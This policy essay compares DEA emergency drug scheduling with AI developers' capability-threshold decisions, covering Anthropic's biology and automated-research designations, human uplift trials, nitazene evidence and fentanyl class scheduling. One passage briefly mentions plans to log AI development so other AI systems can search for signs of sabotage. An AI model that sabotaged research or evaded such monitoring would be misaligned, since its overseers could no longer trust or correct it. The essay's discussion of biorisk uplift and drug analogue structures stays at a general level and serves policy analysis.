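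For known chemical and biological weapons, the rewrite made little practical difference, because Anthropic promised to keep safeguards at least as strong as those it gave Opus 4. At the higher thresholds, the rewrite replaced fixed lists of controls with a more general expectation that a developer can argue convincingly that the risk is contained. Anthropic considered the lists too rigid, but they made it easier for outsiders to check whether the company had kept its promises.

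Four smaller revisions followed between April and July. The May revision redefined the threshold for novel weapons, and the April and July revisions both adjusted the threshold for automated research.

### Designations since then

The table shows how the companies have worded their decisions. It includes one that concerns no particular model.

| Model and date | Domain | Company's position | Safeguards |
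|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | "Could not rule out" the need | ASL-3 |
| ChatGPT agent, July 2025 | Biology and chemistry | No "definitive evidence" | Refusal training, two-stage monitoring |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Biology and chemistry | No "definitive evidence" | Same kind as ChatGPT agent |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | Cybersecurity | Could not rule out High | Monitoring, vetted access for security work |
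| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, September 2026 | Known weapons (CB-1) | "We judge" in the summary, "conservatively treated" in the body | Classifiers, vetted exemptions, weight security |
| Same models | Novel weapons (CB-2) | Not crossed | Wider biology restrictions anyway |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | CB-1 | "We treat" it as having the capability | Same biology safeguards as Fable 5.1 |
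| No single model, November 2026 | AI research | Threshold met, on expected progress | Anthropic still working out the implications |

Google DeepMind's procedure adds an alert level somewhat below each capability threshold. In August 2025 it reported that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had reached the alert level for helping with biological and similar weapons. The company added safeguards while it continued testing, without concluding that the model had reached the threshold itself.

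Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 comes closest to a firm finding in biology. The two are the same model, but Fable is for general use and has extra restrictions on biology and cybersecurity, while Mythos is for vetted users. Anthropic wrote in the summary that it judged the model to have CB-1 capabilities. But in the body it called the question "difficult to say with full confidence" and noted only that the model was generally more capable than predecessors it had "conservatively treated" as having those capabilities. After reviewing the automated tests, it concluded that the model "may" cross the threshold.

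Three weeks later, Anthropic went back to treating a model as having CB-1 capabilities in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. Sixteen months after Opus 4, it still had not clearly replaced "cannot rule out" with "has". It has little reason to try once the safeguards for a threshold are in place, and it acknowledges that it may then spend less time on whether a model has crossed that threshold. This is a sensible use of testers' time, but Anthropic may never gather the evidence that would settle the classification.

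For CB-2, Anthropic decides on safeguards separately from the designation. It determined that Mythos 5.1 fell short of the threshold, because the model had few original ideas and made mistakes that only an expert would catch. It still gave the general-release version the wider restrictions on research biology that it had chosen for the previous model. DEA, by contrast, cannot impose Schedule I rules on a drug in an emergency without placing the drug in Schedule I.

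Cybersecurity shows the same separation. Anthropic's scaling policy has no cyber threshold, but the company restricts cyber work on its general-release models, using filters deliberately set to block some harmless requests too. When a user triggered a safeguard on Fable 5, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). OpenAI's framework does have a cyber threshold, and the company formally designated GPT-5.3-Codex under it as a precaution.

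The newest Claude models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, came out on November 9. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the same division between a restricted model for everyone and a more permissive one for approved organizations. Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the decision but complained that the company had not made clear what result would have changed it. He also worried that a series of modest improvements could make it hard to notice when a model became dangerous, the problem OpenAI had tried to avoid with ChatGPT agent.

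### A threshold met in advance

Anthropic has had more trouble with its threshold for automated AI research than with the one for biology. In February 2026 it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the AI research threshold then in force, but admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every new frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5. It therefore produced much of the documentation that crossing the threshold would have required, while maintaining that no model had crossed it.

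Under the current policy, Anthropic can meet the threshold in two ways. One is for its models to be able to replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is for AI capabilities to improve at twice the normal rate, for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automation. Doubling the rate means making two ordinary years of progress in one. If an ordinary year brings a ninefold gain, the company would have to see about an 81-fold gain (9 × 9) in a year. In July 2026 Anthropic clarified that a steady or slowing pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

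Anthropic can meet the second condition by either observing the doubling or expecting it, and on November 10 it relied on expectation. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the decision in an amendment to Anthropic's stock market listing documents. The company said there that it had met the threshold, based on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress. One day earlier, it had written in the Mythos 5.2 system card that it did not think that model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain.

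The statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the company's overall progress. Mowshowitz nevertheless objected strongly to the finding on Mythos 5.2, pointing out that METR had just estimated that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. In its separate evaluation of the model, METR (2026) thought it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research.

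Anthropic did not know whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it had the safeguards ready. In November 2026 it declared the threshold met while still "evaluating the implications". Its policy lists plans for this point, including ambitious security research and comprehensive logs of AI development that other AI systems would search for signs of sabotage. But the announcement did not put an already prepared set of protections into effect. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so investors reading a prospectus were better placed to notice the decision than people who follow AI safety.

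Anthropic acted on a forecast, as DEA did with MGM-16, but DEA could name the compound. Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected, or when it expected it.

### No notice and no second body

AI companies' frameworks have no equivalent of DEA's notice, 30-day wait or duty to consider HHS's comments. Anthropic gave some informal warning about Opus 4 when it released Sonnet 3.7, but it did not propose a designation and invite objections. A full comment process would be awkward because the company keeps its detailed weapons scenarios secret to avoid helping anyone who might use them.

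Outside specialists take part before a release, though none has the standing that HHS has in drug scheduling. METR tested Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement, using access and information that Anthropic provided. METR drafted the summary of its findings, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. Anthropic's policy also provides for formal outside reviews of its Risk Reports by people with no financial interest in the company. The Long-Term Benefit Trust approves the choice of reviewers and can request a review itself. Reviewers have 30 days to comment after receiving a report, but the policy does not require Anthropic to wait for their comments before a release or allow them to block it.

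Anthropic must commission such a review if a heavily redacted report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated research. The November determination did not name a model, so it is unclear whether this requirement applies yet.

A comment period copied from drug law might not cover the decisions that people most want to contest. The kratom association and SSDP objected to DEA's proposals to control substances, whereas Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had left a model undesignated. A rule requiring notice of each proposed designation would have given him nothing to comment on.

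## How much evidence is enough

Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic had not made clear what test result would have made it conclude that its November 2026 models had reached CB-2. The same complaint applies to DEA, because the statute sets no minimum number of deaths or seizures for an emergency order. A simple decision rule shows what each would have to specify.

### A rule for imposing and ending controls

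Let *p* be the probability that a drug or model is dangerous, *H* the net harm that controls would prevent if it is, and *C* the burden of the controls if it is not. Provisional control is worthwhile when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *H*). This refines the earlier break-even formula by counting in *H* only the harm that the controls would prevent. If traffickers ignored a scheduling order, *H* would be close to zero however deadly the drug.

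If *C* is 1 and *H* is 50, the bar is 1/51, or about 2 percent. An agency that puts the probability of danger at 10 percent should impose controls and look for better evidence.

If a study finds no sign of danger, whether the controls should end depends on how often such studies miss a dangerous drug. Imagine 1,000 drugs about which the agency knows equally little, 100 of them dangerous and 900 harmless. If such studies catch 90 percent of the dangerous drugs and clear 80 percent of the harmless ones, they will clear 720 harmless drugs and 10 dangerous ones, so 1.4 percent of the cleared drugs will be dangerous. That is below the bar, so the controls can end.

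If the study catches only 70 percent of dangerous drugs, it clears 30 of them along with the same 720 harmless ones, so 4 percent of the drugs it clears are dangerous. The controls should then stay, even though the study's result is the same. With these numbers, a study has to catch about 86 percent of dangerous drugs before a negative finding justifies ending the controls. A positive finding would also be inconclusive. The better study would flag 90 dangerous drugs and 180 harmless ones, so only a third of the flagged drugs would be dangerous.

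These results depend on numbers that nobody has measured. If *H* is 5, the bar rises to 17 percent and the agency should never have imposed controls. If *H* is 500, the bar falls to 0.2 percent and even the better study would not justify ending them. If the starting probability is 20 percent instead of 10, the better study lowers it only to 3 percent, and the controls stay. Someone who wants to keep controls in place can always pick an *H* large enough to justify them, and a very large *H* is easy to defend when the feared harm is a pandemic.

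So the rule will not settle an argument between people who disagree about *H*. It is more useful for showing which guess a decision depends on, and how good a study would have to be, before anyone pays for it. It also leaves out the effect of controls on the evidence, which SSDP raised in objecting to the listing of SR-17018.

The three emergency factors in drug law concern *p* and *H* but not *C*, so DEA can issue an order without estimating its cost. The closest thing to a check is the reply from HHS.

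### What DEA knew about seven nitazenes

DEA's October 2025 order on seven nitazenes shows how little evidence about an individual drug can be enough. DEA wrote to HHS on April 15. HHS replied on May 20 that it had no objection and that nobody had approval to sell the drugs or permission to test them in people. DEA published its notice in June.

Most of the evidence on abuse came from seizures. State and local laboratories had reported 184 samples since 2023, and DEA's own laboratories had made 66 identifications, some of which duplicate the state and local reports. DEA added toxicology results for 2024 from CFSRE and a study of hair samples.

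| Nitazene | Seized samples (states) | DEA laboratory identifications | Found in people |
|---|---|---|---|
| N-desethyl etonitazene | 114 (14) | 24 | 11 cases |
| Methylenedioxynitazene | 19 (5) | 2 | 4 cases |
| Ethyleneoxynitazene | 14 (5) | 7 | None cited |
| N,N-dimethylamino etonitazene | 12 (4) | 22 | 2 hair samples |
| N-pyrrolidino isotonitazene | 12 (9) | 4 | 1 case |
| N-desethyl protonitazene | 9 (6) | 7 | 18 cases, 11 of them as a metabolite |
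| 5-methyl etodesnitazene | 4 (1) | None | 6 cases |

One drug accounts for 62 percent of the state and local samples. At the low end, 5-methyl etodesnitazene had appeared four times, all in one state. DEA concedes in a footnote that seizures are not direct evidence of abuse, though it thinks they can support an inference of abuse.

The toxicology is weaker evidence than it appears from the case totals. In 11 of the cases, N-desethyl protonitazene was a breakdown product of protonitazene, which was already in Schedule I, so those people may never have taken the new drug. The cases came from death investigations, hospital admissions, impaired driving and other recreational use. The order says that nitazenes as a group have contributed to numerous deaths, but it gives no death count for these cases or for any of the seven drugs. Several of the seven had also turned up alongside fentanyl, heroin,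 sedatives or other nitazenes, which makes it hard to say which drug caused the harm.

The laboratory results were more uniform. Under an agreement with DEA, the Department of Veterans Affairs ran two kinds of test on opioid receptors outside the body. Binding tests show whether a drug attaches to the receptor, and functional tests show whether the drug then activates it. All seven drugs had profiles similar to those of etonitazene, metonitazene and protonitazene, which are in Schedule I. Drugs that activate the mu-opioid receptor can cause addiction and slow breathing, more so at higher doses, and DEA expected the seven to do the same.

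The order gives no dangerous dose for humans and no estimate of how many people were using the drugs or how quickly users became dependent. Receptor tests cannot provide this information, because the body may absorb or break down two similar drugs quite differently.

DEA's case therefore rests mainly on what it already knew about nitazenes. It had temporarily controlled ten others between August 2020 and July 2024. Given that history, a new nitazene that activates the same receptor and is already on sale is very likely to be dangerous, so DEA could justify acting even if the threshold were higher than 2 percent. DEA could not show ethyleneoxynitazene in a single human sample, so nearly all the evidence that it is harmful comes from other nitazenes. The argument is reasonable, but it would be much weaker for a drug from an unfamiliar family.

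### The European route

The European Union requires a scientific risk assessment before a substance is controlled EU-wide. Under legislation adopted in 2017, member states report new substances to an early warning system run by the EU's drugs agency with help from Europol, the police agency. When the reports raise enough concern, the drugs agency collects what is known about the substance's chemistry, pharmacology, harms and links to organised crime, and has five weeks to write an initial report.

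The European Commission then has two weeks to ask for a full risk assessment, which the agency's scientific committee must deliver within six weeks. If the Commission concludes that the risks are severe, it can add the substance to the EU's legal definition of a drug, unless the European Parliament or the member states' governments object. National governments then have six months to update their criminal law to match, though they can ban a substance earlier.

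The two scientific reports take up to 13 weeks in all, half the time that passed between DEA's letter about the seven nitazenes and its order. The slow part of the European process comes after the assessment, when governments have to change their laws. DEA temporarily scheduled isotonitazene, an earlier nitazene, in August 2020, and the Commission adopted its own measure about two weeks later. The American order applied at once, but European governments had until the following June to comply.

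European assessors often have the same kind of evidence as DEA: seizures, toxicology and receptor tests. But before the EU acts, a scientific committee with no role in enforcement has to weigh that evidence and set out what is missing. In the United States, that happens only if DEA goes on to make the listing permanent.

### Ruling danger out and ruling it in

Anthropic divided the tests in its system card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) into two kinds. A rule-out test aims to show that a model falls below a capability threshold, so it should be easy enough that any dangerous model would pass. A rule-in test aims to show that a model has crossed the threshold, so it should be hard enough that only a dangerous model would pass.

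A rule-out test, which is meant to show that a model is not dangerous, must miss very few dangerous models. A rule-in test, which is meant to show that a model is dangerous, must raise very few false alarms. The same test is seldom good at both. Succeeding at the tasks in a rule-out test does not show that a model is dangerous, and failing those in a rule-in test does not show that it is safe.

Most of Anthropic's tests were rule-out tests, because rule-in tests usually require trials with people and are much harder to run. A company that relies on rule-out tests will sooner or later have a model that scores too high for them to rule out the danger, and will then have no good evidence either way. Anthropic was roughly in this position with Opus 4, although the results were more mixed than "could not rule out" suggests.

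| Test | Anthropic's criterion | Opus 4 | Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning trial with people | Acceptable up to 2.8×, significant added risk from 5× | 2.53× | 1.70× |
| Two long virology tasks | Ruled out below 50%, ruled in above 80% | 83% and 72% | 55% and 63.5% |
| Weapons knowledge questions | Better than experts on at least 27 of 33 | 17 | 17 |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 22.1% | Above | Above |

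On one virology task, Opus 4 scored above the threshold for ruling the capability in. On the knowledge questions, it scored far below the threshold and slightly worse than Sonnet 3.7, though Anthropic put little trust in that test because people had graded the answers by hand. The questions with images were no longer informative because Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten the experts on them.

Both of Sonnet 4's virology scores fell in the middle zone, where Anthropic's criteria called for further evaluation. The company still ruled the capability out, because the model improved only modestly on its predecessor and did much worse than Opus 4 in the other tests. That decision may well have been right, but it required judging the evidence as a whole rather than applying the published criteria alone.

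According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, scores on most of the publicly described multiple-choice biorisk tests have also quickly approached the maximum. If every new model does well on a test, that test cannot be used to rule out dangerous capabilities.

### The planning trial for Opus 4

Anthropic came closest to a rule-in test with a trial in which people tried to plan how to acquire a biological weapon. On its Frontier Red Team page, the company says it chose this design because a quiz does not show whether knowledge is useful in practice, and because a model's help has to be compared with the most accessible alternative, the internet.

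Groups of 8 to 10 participants had up to two days to write a detailed plan. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. The control group averaged 25 percent, compared with 42 percent for people using Sonnet 4 and 63 percent for people using Opus 4. Opus 4 improved scores by a factor of 2.53. Every participant made at least one mistake that counted as a critical failure.

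By Anthropic's own criterion, an uplift of up to 2.8× kept risk at an acceptable level, so Opus 4's uplift of 2.53× in the trial was acceptable. The company decided that it was too close to the limit, which was sensible with groups this small. If the control group had averaged 22 percent instead of 25, the same Opus 4 score would have given an uplift of 2.86×, which is above the limit.

No model could have reached the upper line of 5×, because the control group scored 25 percent and even perfect plans would have produced an uplift of only 4×. Anthropic's alternative criterion, a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, was also out of reach if it means the difference between the two groups' scores. The trial could have provided reassurance, but it probably could not have shown that a model had the capability.

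The trial also measured written plans. Anthropic called text-based trials substantially weaker proxies for real situations, in which people need materials, persistence and practical skill. The company did not know how uplift in these trials translated to real situations, and used a probabilistic model to estimate it.

Few AI developers had run even one human uplift trial. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), part of the advocacy group's comparison of seven developers, listed one for Anthropic and none for the other six.

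### Novices in a laboratory

Until 2026, hardly anyone had tested the separate question of whether a novice can carry out a plan. In a pilot study published in 2025, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory randomly assigned ten employees with no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and ChatGPT. Ten people are too few for a useful estimate of ChatGPT's effect.

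*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reported a much larger trial. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people, mostly undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers off. Opus 4 was among the models from the start. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from.

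The participants used harmless materials to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They got safety training but no instructions for the experiments, and had to choose their own supplies from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing virus particles.

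Only four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 who had the internet but no AI (6.6 percent). No single task showed a statistically significant difference among all participants. Cell culture came closest, with 68.8 percent of the AI group and 55.3 percent of the internet group succeeding. That gap was slightly wider, and statistically significant, among people who attended nearly every session.

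The AI group did get further. Of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, 21 were reached by a larger share of that group. Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in a statistical model chosen after the fact, and estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range ran from 0.74, which would mean AI makes success less likely, to 2.62.

Their observations suggest why the benefit was small. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but often got DNA sequences and reagents wrong, and novices could not easily spot the errors. People in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Over the weeks, people using AI came to think it had helped them less, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped.

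The trial could have missed a real effect, so its main result does not show that the models were harmless. When planning the trial, the researchers assumed that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group would finish the core tasks. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

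These figures can go into the decision rule. Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it doubles a novice's odds, the starting probability of danger is 10 percent, and the trial gives a false alarm 5 percent of the time. After a negative result, the chance that the model is dangerous is still 7 percent, or 3 percent if dangerous means tripling the odds. Both are above the 2 percent threshold in the earlier example, so even an accurate reading of the largest available trial would not have ended the controls.

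### A larger effect on a computer

A second study from February 2026, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), found a much bigger effect, but on a different kind of task. In this study, 57 novices worked on sets of biology problems on a computer, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten had no scientific background and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had technical training and worked either with AI or without it.

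Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with a range of 2.63 to 6.87. They also beat experts who had used the internet but no AI on three of the four question sets with expert scores. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, which suggests that the novices were not getting the most out of the models. Nearly 90 percent of participants reported little difficulty getting information relevant to misuse, despite the models' safeguards.

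The study has weaknesses. Participants knew which condition they were in, a few found some of the questions posted online, and only 11 percent used Opus 4, which came out halfway through. None of this seems likely to explain a fourfold difference, but answering virology questions correctly doesn't show that someone could produce a virus.

How far away a dangerous capability is depends on tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people usually learn by working beside someone who has it. Brent and McKelvey (2025) argue in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that safety assessments rely too much on tacit knowledge as a barrier. Their main example is a Norwegian ultranationalist who completed a series of difficult chemical syntheses to make an explosive.

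The laboratory trial partly supports each side. More than half of the novices with only the internet managed to grow cells, which supports Brent and McKelvey, because experts had expected the task to be hard. It depends on sterile technique and on judging by eye whether cells are healthy. But around 95 percent of participants in both groups failed to complete the core sequence, even with a stocked laboratory and much of the real problem removed. Someone working alone would also have to acquire the materials, set up the laboratory and join the steps together. One determined bomb-maker's success as an amateur chemist does not show how often amateurs would succeed at virology.

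### Whether later results weakened the designation

When Anthropic released Opus 4, it was still evaluating whether the model needed the ASL-3 safeguards, and it left open a return to the lower level. The laboratory trial is the best evidence to appear since, and it somewhat weakened the basis for the designation. In 2025 it was reasonable to fear that a model that raised scores on written plans by a factor of 2.5 would improve performance in the laboratory by a similar amount. The trial makes an effect that large look unlikely for an ordinary novice on a typical task.

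This does not show that the designation was a mistake. The threshold concerns "significant" help, which nobody has quantified, and a 1.4-fold increase could be significant if enough people tried. The main risk may also come from people other than the average novice. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case, since a more skilful user, or one with better tools built around the model, might gain more.

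The results also came too late to help in deciding about Opus 4. The trial ended in August 2025 and the paper appeared the following February, by which time Anthropic had released Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. The results mostly served as a baseline for judging those later models.

### What newer models change

Newer models have done better on the proxy tests. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in April 2026 but did not release to the general public, scored 81 and 94 percent on the two long virology tasks, above the old rule-in line on both. By then Anthropic no longer put much emphasis on the terms "rule-in" and "rule-out". Its revised policy still required it to address each threshold, but gave more weight to an overall assessment of risk.

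Anthropic also changed the trials, recruiting biologists with PhD-level training instead of novices and giving them 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA. Graders looked for 18 kinds of mistake, each of which would make the procedure fail. No one produced a complete protocol, and the 12 people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 such mistakes, compared with 6.6 for the 10 who used Opus 4.6. Anthropic would have considered an average below 1.8 notable.

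People who used the older Opus 4.5 in a previous trial averaged 5.6 mistakes, fewer than those who used its successor. They could spread their 16 hours over four days, while the later groups had three, which may account for some of the difference. But with about ten people in each group, chance could also make a better model look worse, so the improvement with Mythos Preview should be read with some caution too.

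In a separate exercise, ten biologists used Mythos Preview to develop plans for a catastrophic biological agent. Expert graders found no plan that was both much improved by the model and likely to work. The results resembled those for earlier models.

Anthropic also asked specialists to rate a model's help from 0 to 4, where 2 meant that it saves an expert meaningful time. Anthropic treated a median of 2 as a sign of CB-1 capability. Mythos Preview reached that median, and Mythos 5.1 did too among the biologists who rated it in September. Of the three chemists, two thought Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it 0.

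A rating of this kind is an odd basis for CB-1, which concerns people with basic technical training. A model that saves an expert time probably has enough information to help a novice, but the laboratory trial showed that novices can miss much of what a model could provide. Nobody appears to have published a laboratory trial of similar size with a 2026 model. The case for treating the newer models as dangerous by the CB-1 standard therefore rests on better scores in the same sorts of test that overstated practical help in 2025. That case is stronger than the one for Opus 4, but the gap between test scores and practical help remains.

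For CB-2, the trials have become harder to interpret as the models have improved. In June 2026 Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic tried a defensive exercise in which five biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, devised ways to protect crops from an engineered disease. The two teams with plant specialists scored slightly higher, but the graders could not reliably tell their work from the generalists' work. Seven of the nine participants who gave a view thought the task would have been impossible without the model. This suggests that a model can make up for much of a team's missing expertise, at least on paper, though five teams are too few to show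 how much.

MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment of that decision, recommends that Anthropic run larger trials with people, develop new tests for CB-2 with third parties and commission independent risk assessments. Larger trials would help most because, under the decision rule, a company with a very large *H* needs tests that almost never miss, and trials with groups of ten are too small to meet that standard.

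### Observed harm and predicted harm

Drug agencies usually act on observed harm with little scientific research on the substance, while AI companies act on many test results with little or no observed harm. The nitazene order is a partial exception because DEA could draw on decades of research into how opioids stop people breathing. AI developers have tested individual models far more thoroughly than DEA tested ethyleneoxynitazene, but they cannot yet check whether a given test score predicts danger.

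They do have some evidence that people are trying. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) lists biological misuse among the activities the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The broadcaster WDBO reported that one case involved a request for help making a virus more harmful. Such cases make *H* less speculative by showing that demand exists, but a blocked request does not show whether the person could have used the answer.

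Drug agencies also receive evidence without arranging for it. Traffickers rarely obey a scheduling order completely, so laboratories keep finding the drug and learning about its effects. If an AI company's safeguards work, they prevent the events that would have shown whether the company needed them. The company will find out only by paying for trials in which people use the model without safeguards, and it will have to repeat those trials as the models improve.

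## Drug analogues, model variants and the limits of a classification

A company that has to repeat its trials for every new model faces much the same problem as a drug agency pursuing sellers who keep changing their molecules. In both cases, someone has to decide what a classification covers. A seller can escape a classification that names a single substance by making a small chemical change, but one that covers a whole family includes substances that nobody has tested.

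### Synthetic cannabinoids from 2011 to 2023

Synthetic cannabinoids are laboratory-made chemicals that act on the same brain receptor as THC, the main psychoactive compound in marijuana. Scientists made the early ones to study that receptor. Sellers later sprayed such chemicals on dried plants and marketed the result as "herbal incense" or a legal high, under names like Spice and K2. US customs officers first found a shipment in November 2008.

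DEA temporarily scheduled five synthetic cannabinoids in March 2011. According to DEA's *Background Information and Evaluation of ‘Three Factor Analysis’* (2014), seizures of the five soon fell, but others quickly took their place. The same thing happened after each of the next two scheduling orders.

| Emergency order | Drugs it named | What sellers turned to next |
|---|---|---|
| March 2011 | JWH-018 and four others | UR-144, XLR11, AKB48 |
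| May 2013 | UR-144, XLR11, AKB48 | PB-22, AB-FUBINACA and two others |
| February 2014 | PB-22, AB-FUBINACA and two others | AB-CHMINACA, AB-PINACA, THJ-2201 |
| 2015 | AB-CHMINACA, AB-PINACA, THJ-2201 | Further generations |
| December 2023 | MDMB-4en-PINACA and five others | |

*The Spicy Story of Cannabimimetic Indoles* lists more emergency orders on the same family in 2016, 2017, 2019 and 2021, between the dates in the last two rows.

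THJ-2201 differs by only one atom from AM-2201, which Congress had put in Schedule I by name in 2012. Congress also added a class definition that year, but all three drugs DEA scheduled in 2015 fell outside it. Two of the three had never appeared in the scientific literature before they were sold on the street.

Scheduling a substance by name encourages substitutes because buyers want the effect and mostly don't care which molecule produces it. Anyone can read the schedules to see which molecules to avoid, and the drugs already listed show chemists what sort of structure works. In its 2023 order, DEA described small changes "intended to avoid prosecution while maintaining the pharmacological effects".

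The emergency procedure was also too slow to keep up. DEA wrote to HHS about the six drugs in that order in January 2022 and did not schedule them until almost 23 months later. By March 2022, state and local laboratories had reported MDMB-4en-PINACA 9,566 times. Türkiye named drugs much faster, scheduling 125 compounds between 2011 and 2014, but *Drug-Induced Deaths in Türkiye, 2010–2024* found that this did not interrupt the turnover of compounds. Synthetic cannabinoids accounted for half of the country's drug deaths in 2023 and 2024.

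### Proving similarity under the analogue law

Congress had tried to take away the advantage of novelty in 1986, with the Controlled Substance Analogue Enforcement Act. An analogue is a substance close in structure or effect to a controlled drug but not itself in the schedules. Under the Act, prosecutors can treat one as a Schedule I drug if it is intended for human consumption and is similar enough to a drug in Schedule I or II. The Act has two tests of similarity:

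- The chemical structure is "substantially similar".
- The stimulant, depressant or hallucinogenic effect is substantially similar or greater. What the seller claims or intends the effect to be can also count.

Official summaries differ on whether a substance must pass both tests. *Synthetic Opioids* (2021), by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, joins the tests with "and". The Congressional Research Service's *An Expiration Date for Temporary Control of Fentanyl Analogues* (2025) joins them with "or". The statute's wording is ambiguous, but most federal appeals courts that have ruled on it require similar structure as well as similar effect. If a similar effect were enough, concentrated caffeine might count as an analogue of a controlled stimulant.

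Neither test is easy to prove. The Act does not define "substantially similar", and nobody can ethically give a new street drug to volunteers to measure its effect, so expert witnesses have to extrapolate. The defence can call its own experts, and the jury has to choose between them. Officials described this to GAO as a "battle of the experts". They cited one substance that counted as an analogue in two prosecutions but not in a third.

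Prosecutors therefore avoid the Act when they can. Of the 194 fentanyl analogue cases that federal prosecutors reported for fiscal year 2019, at least 143 had charges that also involved a Schedule I drug. Sellers try to get around the human consumption requirement by printing "not for human consumption" on the packet, although DEA maintains that the label is no defence.

The analogue law has an advantage over listing by name because it applies to a new molecule on the day someone first sells it. It also makes the government show that the particular substance resembles a dangerous one. But a jury decides this only at trial, and another jury does not have to agree.

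### The fentanyl class order

By early 2018, DEA had used eight emergency orders in about three years to schedule 17 relatives of fentanyl, while foreign manufacturers kept producing new ones. The agency had counted only nine in its notice in the Federal Register (2017) at the end of December, so it had added eight in less than six weeks.

On February 6, 2018, DEA tried class-wide scheduling, which means controlling every substance that fits a structural definition, including ones nobody has tested. The fentanyl molecule has a piperidine ring (five carbon atoms and a nitrogen) in the middle. On one side is a phenethyl group, a short carbon chain ending in a benzene ring. On the other is a nitrogen atom that carries a second benzene ring, the aniline ring, and a small propionyl group. A substance belongs to the class if it is related to fentanyl by at least one of these changes:

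| Part of the molecule | Change |
|---|---|
| Benzene ring of the phenethyl group | Any other single ring in its place, with or without attachments |
| Phenethyl group as a whole | Substitution with alkyl, alkenyl, alkoxyl, hydroxyl, halo, haloalkyl, amino or nitro groups |
| Piperidine ring | Substitution with any of the same groups, or with ester or ether groups |
| Aniline ring | Any aromatic single ring in its place, with or without attachments |
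| Propionyl group | Another acyl group in its place |

A substance can combine more than one of these changes. Para-fluoro furanyl fentanyl, for example, has a fluorine atom on the aniline ring and a different acyl group from fentanyl's. The class excludes substances that are already scheduled by name or have FDA approval. DEA's *Chemical Names of Previously Controlled Fentanyl Related Substances* (2019) named five substances the agency had identified as members, but the order had applied to them since it took effect.

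DEA chose a definition based on structure alone so that a chemist could tell from the molecule whether the order covered it. HHS officials told GAO that adding a test of pharmacological activity would have kept harmless substances out. Congress had required both structure and activity in its 2012 definition of synthetic cannabinoids. But with a test of activity, nobody would know whether a new substance was illegal until a laboratory had studied it, and the order was meant to control substances before they reached the market.

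The definition covers potentially thousands of substances whose effects nobody knows. By March 2021, HHS had analysed 15 of them and found that all were active opioids with a high potential for abuse. That is good evidence about the substances being sold, but traffickers choose ones that work, so the 15 are not representative of the rest. In 1985, DEA scheduled two fentanyl analogues because of their structure, then found no evidence of abuse potential. It wrote the 2018 definition to exclude both.

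Some of the untested substances might also be useful. Of the 31 analogues DEA has scheduled by name that would otherwise fit the definition, five are in Schedule II because doctors use them. One of these, remifentanil, relieves pain during surgery. A similar drug discovered today would be in Schedule I from the beginning.

### What happened to fentanyl analogues

Police laboratory reports of fentanyl analogues that were not individually scheduled fell 89 percent, from 7,058 in 2016 and 2017 to 787 in 2018 and 2019. DEA officials attributed the fall to the class order, and other Justice Department officials thought the order had probably reduced overdose deaths.

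Much of that fall comes from how GAO had to count. DEA had scheduled 11 analogues by name shortly before the class order, so reports of those drugs no longer belonged in the total. Adding back the 5,065 such reports from 2018 and 2019 gives 5,852, only 17 percent below the original 7,058. The comparison is rough because GAO does not say how many of those 7,058 reports concerned the same 11 drugs. Reports of all fentanyl analogues and related compounds, including those already scheduled, rose from 28,464 to 43,967.

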